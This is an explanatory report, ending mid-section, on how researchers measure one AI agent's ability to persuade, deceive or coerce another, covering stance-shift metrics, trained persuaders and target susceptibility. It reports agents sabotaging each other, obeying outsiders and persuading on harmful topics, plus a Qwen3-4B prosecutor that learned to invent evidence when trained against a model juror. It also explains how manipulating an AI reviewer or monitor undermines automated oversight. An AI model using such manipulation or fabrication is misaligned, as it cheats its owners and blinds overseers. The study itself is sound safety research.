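# Measuring an AI's ability to manipulate other AI systems

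## What it means for one AI to manipulate another

An AI system manipulates another when it steers the other's behaviour by means that the other system, or the people it works for, would reject if they saw them. Most research on manipulation by AI has studied human victims. AI victims became a practical concern as companies gave AI systems jobs in which they deal with each other, such as booking, buying, writing software and checking paperwork. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that earlier work on AI systems influencing one another dealt almost entirely with jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) and largely overlooked ordinary argument, lies and threats.

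The systems in question run on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text they receive. On its own, a language model only produces words. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it work in a loop. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, use "AI agent" for a system built on a language model that can plan and act towards a goal over many steps. The agents in their study had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and a computer's command line. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the model, shapes an agent through training, and the owner shapes it through instructions and permissions. Other people can also write to the agent, and in that study the agents sometimes obeyed them.

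### Where agents meet

AI agents sometimes negotiate with each other on behalf of different people. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, says that in this situation Claude should be courteous to the other agent as long as that agent is courteous in return. Claude need not follow the other agent's instructions, and it may treat the agent with suspicion if it turns hostile.

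Agents also work in teams. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. But agents with the same owner may not share a goal. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model had instructions to translate the same program into three different languages, and they began to sabotage each other's work.

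The search for security flaws also involved review, the third kind of meeting. The agents checked one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid. In other settings, an agent might review another agent's code or check whether a proposal complies with a privacy policy. A reviewer has power that a teammate lacks, because its approval allows the work to proceed.

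People in all these situations rely on institutions that agents mostly lack. Anthropic writes that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A human negotiator who lies may suffer for it next year, when the other side remembers.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Suppose Ana and Ben need to meet for an hour, and each has an assistant agent to arrange it. Ana prefers Tuesday morning and Ben prefers Thursday. Ana's assistant is the influencer, the agent doing the steering, and Ben's is the target. The definitions below come from Smith and colleagues, who based an experiment on them.

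Persuasion changes what the target does by giving it arguments, information or framings, without lies or threats. Ana's assistant points out, truthfully, that the client's deadline falls on Wednesday, so a Thursday meeting would be too late. Ben's assistant checks the deadline and accepts Tuesday because Tuesday now looks better.

Deception changes what the target does by making it believe something false. For example, Ana's assistant writes that she will be on a flight all Thursday, when her calendar that day is empty. Unlike persuasion, deception requires the influencer to work out what the target cannot check and to keep the story consistent from one message to the next.

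Coercion works by threatening or imposing penalties. Ana's assistant, which controls the office's room bookings, threatens to cancel the room Ben has reserved for a job interview unless Ben's assistant accepts Tuesday. Ben's assistant now has a reason to agree that is unrelated to whether Tuesday suits the meeting.

Shapira and colleagues use words like "believe" only as shorthand for what an AI agent visibly does and reports, and make no claim about its inner experience. In this sense, Ben's assistant believes the flight exists if it tells Ben about the flight or plans around it.

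Real exchanges mix the methods. A threat may be easier to accept when it comes with a justification. Ana's assistant might also threaten to cancel a booking it has no power to cancel, which would be both coercion and deception.

### Where legitimate influence ends

AI agents should influence each other. A reviewer should change its assessment when it sees good evidence against it, and two assistants scheduling a meeting may need to change their plans to agree on a time. The difficulty is in saying which kinds of influence are objectionable.

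*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation of humans from rational persuasion by the process used. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or leaves them no worse off. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

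Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds cases that each one misses. Secrecy is a popular criterion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of a tool for exposing manipulation to users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits an adviser with a secret sponsor, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since their targets usually know what is going on, and it would leave out an open threat.

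Studies also use these labels differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, deception as a kind of manipulation, and coercion as separate. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses "manipulation" to cover bribes, threats, deception and even rational argument, so long as the AI system uses them to sway employees towards outcomes that harm those employees or their company. Manipulation rates from two studies may therefore measure different things.

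Most of these criteria are harder to apply when the target is a machine. People have a rough idea of what sober deliberation looks like in a person and how fear or tiredness affects it, but there is no agreed account of which of a language model's responses to a message count as deliberation. Secrecy is no easier to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that even human subjects may be wrong about what a system is doing to them, and that asking them about it can prompt them to say yes. A model's report on itself is hardly better evidence. Harm is also harder to assess because the target is not known to have feelings that could be hurt.

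An AI agent has a task, tools and an owner. Smith and colleagues refer to an agent's "functional dependencies", such as the job it must finish, the tools it relies on and the measures of its performance, all of which a threat can target. The task also helps to settle which reasons are relevant. When the assistants are choosing a meeting time, the client's deadline is relevant but Ana's job title is not. The owner can judge whether the influence was manipulative. Ben, for example, could read the whole exchange afterwards and say whether he objects to how Ana's assistant influenced his.

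Manipulation is influence by means that the target, or the people it serves, would reject if they saw them. Anthropic's constitution similarly defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The people an AI serves would reject both deception and coercion, so both count as manipulation. Some persuasion does too. For example, Ben could fairly complain if Ana's assistant said nothing false but kept bringing up her seniority, and his own assistant gave way because it tends to defer to titles.

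Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose Ana is free on Thursday, but her assistant never mentions it. Dassanayake and colleagues class the selective omission of contrary evidence as implicit deception. Yet few people expect a negotiator to volunteer the other side's best argument, and Ben might well not mind.

It is also unclear whether an influencer manipulates a target by changing only its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer. The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. Ana's assistant could constrain Ben's in the same way by reserving every free meeting room on Thursday, which would leave only Tuesday. Ben's assistant would hold no false belief and would have received no threat, but Ben would probably still object.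 Test designers have to decide beforehand whether such a move counts as manipulation.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Manipulation overlaps with two better-known ways of subverting a language model, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* defines prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as getting past the model's safety mechanisms. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* also treats them as different concepts that people often confuse. However, Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, which publish widely used catalogues of threats, both classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

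Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's input together and in the same form, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains. A message from another agent also arrives as text, so its form doesn't distinguish it from an instruction.

In the narrower sense of manipulation, the target keeps working on its own task. Ben's assistant still tries to find Ben a good slot, but reaches a different conclusion about which slot that is. It would be following someone else's orders after a successful prompt injection, or doing something its safety training should have made it refuse after a jailbreak.

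The boundary between deception and injection is unclear when a message claims someone's authority. Suppose Ana's assistant writes, falsely, that Ben has already agreed to Tuesday. If Ben's assistant weighs this as a report and accepts it, the case is deception. If it treats the same sentence as Ben's instruction and obeys, the case looks more like injection. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to treat instructions it finds in such inputs as information, not as commands. An agent that always followed that rule would never obey an injected instruction, but it could still believe a lie, because a lie is also information. Argument can also be used to jailbreak a model, by persuading it to drop a refusal. Smith and colleagues accept that jailbreaking is a form of influence between agents, and leave it out of their experiment only because others have already studied it at length.

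### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when asked, and propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A model may be able to manipulate other models but rarely do so, just as most locksmiths could burgle a house but never do. A test of capability therefore doesn't measure propensity.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. They gave one version of their model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave a second version the covert goal without telling it to use those tactics, and instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict their success. This is a good reason not to judge a model's ability by counting manipulative tactics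 in a transcript, although the targets were human and the finding may not carry over to machines. The second version's use of the tactics was also partly prompted, since it still had a hidden goal to pursue.

Carroll and colleagues draw a related distinction between incentive and behaviour. Training may reward a system for influencing people, but the system may never learn to do so, for instance because it had too little data or capacity.

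The difference between capability and propensity matters most when a developer has to argue that a model is safe to use. Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, that the model could not manipulate successfully even if disposed to, from a trustworthiness argument, that it could but will not. Capability tests can support the inability argument, but the trustworthiness argument needs evidence of propensity, which is harder to get because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In practice, the two are hard to measure separately, because a model that refuses to make threats gets the same score as one that makes them badly.

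### The parts of a test

Every test of this ability needs the same six parts, whatever the setting.

| Part | What it is | In the scheduling example |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer | The agent whose ability is under test | Ana's assistant |
| Target | The agent it tries to steer | Ben's assistant |
| Goal | The result the influencer should bring about | A meeting on Tuesday |
| Channel | The route by which it can reach the target, and for how long | Up to eight messages, plus the room-booking tool |
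| Baseline | What happens when nobody tells the influencer to influence the target | How often Tuesday wins in ordinary scheduling |
| Outcome | What the researcher records at the end | The day in the calendar |

The baseline is the hardest part to get right. Suppose Tuesday wins in 30 of 100 runs when Ana's assistant simply looks for a time, and in 55 of 100 when it is told to persuade. The effect is 25 percentage points, and reporting 55% as the effect would more than double it. The baseline runs also have to be comparable. If Ben's assistant hears one proposal in the baseline runs and eight in the others, some of the gap may come from the extra chances to say yes. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversation with static information cards that were themselves one-sided, so the effect they measured is what conversation added to one-sided written information.

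Some outcomes are stronger evidence of manipulation than others. The same researchers recorded people's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked them to commit to an action in principle, and then to commit money. For agents, the equivalent gap is between what a target writes and what it does. Ben's assistant could agree that Tuesday sounds sensible and still book Thursday. Any score also depends on both the influencer's skill and the target's susceptibility (how readily it gives way), so the same influencer can score very differently against another target.

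In bargaining, an owner whose agent gives in too easily gets worse terms and may never find out why. The ability to manipulate other agents can also harm outsiders when agents collude, because an agent that sets out to fix prices has to persuade its competitors' agents to join and keep cooperating. Automated review is probably the most serious case for safety. When one AI system approves another's code or monitors its conduct, the review no longer protects against an agent that can manipulate its reviewer.

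## Changing another model's stated answer

The simplest way to test one model's influence on another is to ask the target model a question, let the other model talk to it, and ask the question again. If Ben's assistant rates Tuesday at 3 out of 7 before hearing from Ana's assistant and at 5 afterwards, its rating has moved two points. The test needs no tools or task, so researchers can repeat it over thousands of questions and many pairs of models. It records the target's stated answers but not its actions.

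### Stance shift

Stance shift is the change in a target's stated position on a fixed scale from before a conversation to after it. Lech Mazur's persuasion benchmark measures it on a seven-point scale. Mazur questions the target repeatedly in hidden probes outside the conversation, and has influencers argue both sides of each topic.

An average over several probes is steadier than a single answer, because language models choose their words partly at random and a target may answer 4 and then 5 with nothing said in between. Hiding the probes from the influencer matters because the target might give a polite rating if the influencer could see it.

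Having an influencer argue both for and against a claim separates its effect on the target from the target's own drift. Suppose the target moves 1.5 points towards the claim when the influencer argues for it, but only 0.5 points away when the influencer argues against it. The target may drift towards the claim whenever it reasons about it for longer. Half the sum of the two movements, 1 point, then estimates the influencer's effect, and half the difference, 0.5 points, estimates the drift. Testing only the "for" side would attribute all 1.5 points to the influencer.

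When a question has a right answer, it also matters whether the influencer is pushing towards it or away from it. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests both directions on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using hard multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o began with 56% of its answers correct. Three rounds of misleading persuasion cut that to 27%, because the model abandoned about half of its correct answers. Three rounds of persuasion towards the truth raised it to 94%, because the model gave up 85% of its wrong answers. Both results are needed to see that the model yields easily in either direction, and more easily towards the truth, although it may also have been less sure of the answers it got wrong.

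### The targeted persuasion score

A target model can become much less sure of an answer and still give it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a test that records only the most probable answer misses any shift in the probabilities that doesn't change which answer that is. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted persuasion score to capture such shifts. It measures how far a piece of text, placed before the question, moves the model's probabilities towards a distribution the researcher has chosen, such as one that puts all the probability on a single answer.

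For this they need a distance between two probability distributions, and they use the Wasserstein distance. Each distribution can be pictured as a set of sandpiles, one for each possible answer, with one unit of sand in total. The researcher sets a cost, c(x, y), for moving a unit of sand from answer x to answer y. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each answer to each other answer so that the first set of piles turns into the second. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

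W(p, q) = the minimum, over all plans, of the sum of (amount moved from x to y) × c(x, y)

The targeted persuasion score is the distance to the desired distribution without the text, minus the distance with it:

score = W(before, desired) − W(after, desired)

A positive score means that the text brought the model closer to the desired answer.

Suppose a researcher asks Ben's assistant which of three days is best, and Ana's assistant wants Tuesday. Moving probability by one day counts as 0.5 per unit, and moving it by two days counts as 1.

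| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Distance from certainty about Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.85 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70 |

The score is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Thursday is still the most probable answer, so a test of the top answer alone would find no effect. Tuesday's own probability hasn't changed either. But Ben's assistant is now much less committed to Thursday, and has moved towards a day that Ana's assistant likes better. (Because the desired distribution is certain of one day, only one transport plan exists here. The search for the cheapest plan matters when the desired distribution covers several answers.)

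The score depends on the costs. If moving probability from any other answer to the desired one costs 1, the score is the change in the desired answer's probability, which is zero in this example. For answers without a natural order, Nguyen and colleagues base the cost on how similar two answers are in meaning. Scores from studies with different cost functions are therefore not comparable.

An earlier measure, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured the size of a change in probabilities but not its direction. Using their own score, Nguyen and colleagues found that contradictory information swayed a model more when it appeared at the start or end of a long text than in the middle. This pattern was not visible from the top answers alone. The main obstacle to wider use of the score is that companies often withhold their models' full answer probabilities, so researchers have to estimate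 them by asking the same question many times.

### Persuade Me If You Can

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) paired models as influencer and target. The target first gave its view of a claim and a rating from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). This opening message and rating were the same for every influencer the target faced on that claim. The influencer then argued for the claim, whatever its own opinion, sending one message in the short version and up to four in the long one. The target then gave a final rating.

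The researchers used 961 matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions.

A target that starts at 4 can rise by only one point, while a target that starts at 1 can rise by four. Bozdag and colleagues therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 2 to 4 is two of a possible three points, so it scores 0.67. A fall from 2 to 1 is the largest possible fall, so it scores −1. This makes different starting points comparable, but it also means that for a target that starts at 2, a one-point fall counts three times as much as a one-point rise.

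Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-4o were the strongest influencers, about 30% more effective than Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku. The influencers ranked nearly the same on opinions as on facts, but the targets' susceptibility depended heavily on the subject. Most of the change in the targets' answers followed the influencer's first two messages. Most influencers were also more effective when they agreed with the claim. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers' checks on their method still matter.

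The design relies on targets reporting their own positions. Human annotators read 125 of the conversations and judged at each turn whether the target agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgments matched the target's own rating 76% of the time. The researchers also gave targets multiple-choice questions afterwards. On the factual questions, targets both gave a supportive rating and chose the false answer in 64% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. That is better evidence than a rating alone, although choosing a quiz answer has no consequences for the target.

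When the researchers asked for ratings repeatedly with no conversation, most targets were fairly steady, but Llama-3.1-8B's opening rating differed from its average by 1.13 points on the five-point scale. A one-point shift in a single conversation with that model is therefore very weak evidence that the conversation changed its answer.

The other problem was that a rating taken mid-conversation could measure the target's agreement with the influencer instead of with the original claim. On factual questions, ratings dropped at the final question, when the researchers reminded the target of that claim. Bozdag and colleagues found that some targets had persuaded the influencer that the claim was false. The influencer was by then defending the truth, and the targets agreed with it, so they gave high ratings that looked like support for the false claim. This is a good reason to restate the claim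 in full every time the target is asked for a rating.

### How far the truth can go

None of these scores shows whether the influencer lied. An influencer that never lies can still choose what the target learns, and in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a persuader can gain from this choice. In their best-known example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and chooses what kind of investigation to run, but has to report the result truthfully.

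Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30% chance that a defendant is guilty is below the 50% needed to convict. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions by choosing a less accurate investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60.

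No investigation could produce more convictions. The judge is Bayesian, meaning that the judge updates beliefs by the rules of probability, so the judge's beliefs in guilt after seeing evidence must average out to the original belief of 30%. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 50%, so at most 60 of 100 cases can end in conviction.

The judge in this example knows how the investigation works, hears nothing false and makes no mistake, yet half the people convicted are innocent. This counts as persuasion, though the public the judge serves could reasonably object to it. The outcome depends on the prosecutor committing to the investigation in advance, because a judge would be more suspicious of a prosecutor who could quietly drop an inconvenient result.

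Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a test on this theory. The influencer tries to raise a target's support for a claim on a seven-point scale, in either one round or three. The 475 test cases came from online debates and earlier persuasion research, and the target in the main comparison was Llama-3.1-8B. The average gains, in points on the scale, included these:

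| Influencer | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Stronger models gained more, and all of them gained far more from three rounds than from one. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, is the model that Bozdag and colleagues found so unsteady. Random changes in its answers should largely cancel out over 475 cases, but it might also change its answers simply because it is asked to reconsider. A run with three rounds of neutral prompting would measure that effect. Mistral-7B was an easier target. Even a three-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.34 points against it in three rounds, more than DeepSeek-R1 gained against Llama-3.1-8B.

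The theory fits these experiments only loosely. The influencer makes no binding commitment about what it will disclose, and many of the claims are matters of opinion, with no hidden fact like the defendant's guilt. The averages are also hard to reconcile with a Bayesian target. A Bayesian who knew that the influencer would always argue in favour should end up, on average over many claims, about where it started, unless it had underrated those claims. An average gain of more than a point suggests that the target didn't discount the one-sided arguments enough. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are imperfect Bayesians. In practice their test measures stance shift, and the theory is useful mainly for showing that influence doesn't require lies.

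### Influencers trained to persuade

All the influencers so far were general-purpose models that had been told to persuade but not trained to do it, so their results don't show how much they could improve with practice. Reinforcement learning provides that practice by having a model attempt a task many times and making the behavior that earns high rewards more likely. Here the reward is how much the target's answer changes.

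Cheng and You trained the three-billion-parameter Llama this way, and its average three-round gain against the target used in training rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved a little against two models not used in training. It still scored slightly below an untrained Llama-3.1-8B.

Later attempts at training worked far better. In August 2026, Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues reported in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* that training raised an influencer's success rate from about 24% to over 93% against the target it trained on. The skill carried over unevenly to other models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a different training method. An influencer trained against the open model Qwen3-14B won acceptance in 52% of conversations with that model, and in 75% with GPT-5.6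 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was used in its training. Against all three models, it outperformed every influencer in the comparison that relied on prompting alone.

What the influencer learns to do matters as much as how often it succeeds. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could compare the prosecutor's claims with it and count the invented ones. After each of three speeches, the target, playing a juror, stated how likely it was to convict. In the harder version, that likelihood started at 10%.

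Before training, Qwen3-4B raised that stubborn juror's figure by 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised the figure by 86 points, out of a possible 90. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Nobody had told the model to invent claims, but the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved, and inventions were among the tactics most strongly associated with that movement. The habit also spread to tasks outside the training, in which the model tried to get a buyer to view a house or gave a patient nutritional advice. The study used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as both juror and checker, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the verdicts and the count of invented claims.

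The influencer may have been unable to tell that some of its claims were invented. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was true according to the evidence. The models became worse at spotting the false ones as training went on. Yet teaching them to spot fabrications almost perfectly hardly reduced their use of misleading and coercive tactics. The juror reached its verdict on a false belief whether or not the prosecutor knew the claim was false.

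Honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty for misleading and coercive tactics, the smaller model's use of them fell by more than half. Its persuasiveness grew by only about 27%, compared with about 75% when it was trained without the penalty. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed in length and starting instructions, but it suggests that a good part of the gain from training without the penalty came from manipulative tactics.

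These results show that a prompt-only test gives only a lower bound on what a model could do after training. A researcher who saw only the 24% success rate would have badly underestimated that model. The gap matters in practice for models with freely downloadable weights, because anyone with modest computing resources can do the training. Wei and colleagues also warn that developers may accidentally strengthen this ability when they train models on tasks such as negotiation, where success depends on persuading another agent.

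An influencer trained against one target may learn that target's quirks, which would make its score against that target overstate its general ability. A fuller test would report the influencer's scores with prompting alone and after training, both measured on targets not used in training.

### Model targets as stand-ins for people

Much of this research aimed to learn about people. Researchers use model targets because they are cheap and nobody gets hurt, but the results carry over to humans only if models change their answers in roughly the way humans do.

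Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, doubt this. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues write that other researchers widely dispute the assumption that language models adequately model human thinking. Their shorter account, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), calls simulations of this kind unrealistic and unreliable as models of belief.

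Their alternative, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The eval instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and a separate model judges whether each message attempts this. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions about cake to incitement to murder. The simulated user only keeps the conversation going, so it doesn't need realistic beliefs. Many models tried to persuade on seriously harmful topics. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious, did so in around 30% of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of those topics, depending on the type of harm, but almost never refused after Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. These results are useful for assessing a model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, but a willing model may be a poor persuader.

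Linch (2026) raises a broader objection in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Linch argues that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking, and that even experiments on people are contrived. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, 2026) reports that frontier models beat expert human persuaders in conversation, but according to Linch, these were single sessions on set topics, and the real donations in one of the experiments were fractions of a pound. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world, and places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional. The argument concerns human targets, but it applies at least as strongly to simulated ones, because simulating the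 target is a further difference between the experiment and the world.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, showed language models the evidence from Old Bailey trials piece by piece, with no advocate arguing a side. They found that large models updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, which people often don't do. One standard model of human judgement, due to the economist David Grether, raises the prior odds to one power and the strength of the evidence to another. For a Bayesian, both powers are 1.

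Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty (odds of 3 to 7), and a new piece of evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. A Bayesian juror multiplies the odds by four, reaches 12 to 7, or 63%, and convicts. A juror who underweights evidence by raising that factor of four to the power of 0.5 only doubles the odds, reaches 6 to 7, or 46%, and acquits. A researcher who tested a prosecutor only on the first juror would overestimate the prosecutor's ability to persuade.

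Cheng and colleagues found that large models could imitate several such patterns when given the equations, but small models needed training to do so. Small influencers trained against a mixture of these simulated jurors shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian ones. Researchers can therefore make their stand-ins more varied, but they still need human data to know which mixture resembles the people they care about.

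Some evidence supports using models as stand-ins for people. In the short version of their test, Bozdag and colleagues ranked three Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic study with human participants. This is encouraging, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. A model target may also be good enough to rank influencers but still give a poor estimate of how far each would move a person.

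A study of how well one AI can influence another can use a target model that doesn't think like a human, because the model isn't standing in for one. Making the target more human would be a mistake, since AI purchasing agents and code reviewers will have whatever odd weaknesses their underlying models have.

A test tells us more about the agents people use when its target closely resembles them. Bozdag and colleagues briefly instructed their targets to be sensible and weigh the claim, but the targets had no owner, no budget and no way to look anything up. An agent with a search tool might be harder to fool, and an agent under pressure to finish a job might be easier to push. Researchers can narrow this gap much further than they could with people, because they can take the model a company uses, with the same instructions and tools, and put it through the same conversation a thousand times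 from the same starting point. The result holds for that version of the model, so they have to repeat the test when the company replaces it.

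## Why some models give way and others do not

A score for influence depends on both the influencer and the target. If Ana's assistant fails to talk Ben's out of Thursday, Ana's may argue badly, Ben's may be hard to persuade, or the two may be a bad match. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing several influencers against the same set of targets.

### Splitting a score between two models

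A simple additive model treats each result as a sum:

shift = overall average + influencer effect + target effect + pair effect + noise

The influencer effect is how much more than average this influencer moves targets, across all targets. The target effect is how much more than average this target moves, across all influencers. The pair effect is specific to this combination of influencer and target, and noise is the variation between runs of the same test.

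Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, provide numbers to try this on. They had a model classify a text, showed it another model's opposite answer with a short explanation, and asked it to classify the text again. Their influence score runs from 0 (no movement towards the other answer) to 1 (a complete switch). One task was to judge whether short texts were sarcastic. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B scored as follows when each faced the other and a copy of itself:

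| | Llama as influencer | Qwen as influencer | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama as target | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Qwen as target | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Influencer's average | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The overall average score is 0.40. Llama averages 0.52 as a target, so its target effect is +0.12, and Qwen's is −0.12. Qwen averages 0.48 as an influencer, so its influencer effect is +0.08, and Llama's is −0.08. With no pair effect, Llama would move Qwen by 0.40 − 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.20. The actual figure is 0.13, so the pair effect and noise together account for −0.07. Only repeated runs can separate the two. Here the margin of error on each score is at most 0.01, so noise explains little of the gap.

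With Llama as the only influencer, the Llama target appears far more susceptible than the Qwen target (0.51 against 0.13). The difference is much smaller when Qwen is the only influencer (0.53 against 0.43).

Part of this pair effect comes from the choice of texts. A model can disagree with its own copy only on texts where its answers vary from run to run, while two different models can disagree on many others. On texts where both models' answers vary, Llama moves Qwen by 0.14 and Qwen moves Llama by 0.59. Using those figures in the table reduces the pair effect to about 0.05.

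OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a much larger gap. On the sarcasm task, it scored 0.67 when its own copy was targeting it and 0.14 on average when other models were targeting it. The choice of texts explains little of this gap, because other models still moved it by only 0.14 to 0.21 on texts where both models' answers varied.

### The target matters more than the influencer

Laustsen and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from four companies. The tasks covered sarcasm, whether a statement was positive or negative, and yes-or-no questions that need common sense. The four largest models faced each other in every combination, and the smaller ones faced only the larger model from their own family. The influencers gave their answers and reasons without being told to persuade, so a model that was trying to persuade might have scored higher.

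Even so, most scores were above 0.5. Susceptibility varied about twice as much across models and tasks as persuasiveness did (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10), so it is more useful to know which model is being persuaded than which is persuading.

Size was a poor predictor of which model would influence the other more. Small Gemma and Llama models influenced larger models in their own families at least as much as the larger ones influenced them, although a small Qwen model had little effect on a large one.

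A model's certainty was also a poor guide to how well it resisted manipulation. Across models and tasks, the more consistent models tended to be easier to move (a rank correlation of 0.61). Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the most susceptible target, at 0.89. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer between runs on 58% of those texts and was the least susceptible, at 0.28. A likely reason is that a model can be consistent because it favors one answer, not because it knows the right one. Gemma gave the same label to 92% of the texts in every run, although human annotators had split the texts about evenly between the two labels.

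A target with a low influence score may still have changed its answers, because targets sometimes moved away from the influencer's answer. Laustsen and colleagues scored this backfiring separately. Qwen barely moved towards Llama on the sarcasm task, but its backfiring score was −0.58. Averaging movements in both directions would have hidden this.

The target effect also depends on the prompt. In the main experiment, targets could see their own earlier answer and explanation. When the researchers removed these, Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.76, while Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53. Qwen's resistance had come mostly from seeing its earlier answer and explanation, so an agent that loses access to its earlier reasoning during a long task could become much easier to steer.

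The Adversarial Resource Extraction Game (*AREG*; Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim, 2026) tests whether models that are good at persuading are also good at resisting persuasion. One model played a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and had up to ten turns to get as much as it could of another model's private $100 budget. A third model recorded only firm promises to pay. Eight models played each other in both roles, for a total of 280 games, and received separate ratings for persuading and resisting.

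The models' ratings for persuading and resisting correlated only weakly, at 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading but fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked first at resisting but fifth at persuading. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. This rules out treating the two skills as one, but they may still be related.

Ratings for resisting persuasion spanned 192 points, while ratings for persuading spanned only 74, so here too the models differed more as targets than as persuaders. GPT-5.2 gave no opponent more than about 10% of its money, while the older Mixtral 8x7B lost up to 65% to DeepSeek. Sakhawat and colleagues found no link between a model's scale and its performance either.

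### What changes susceptibility

#### Visible reasoning

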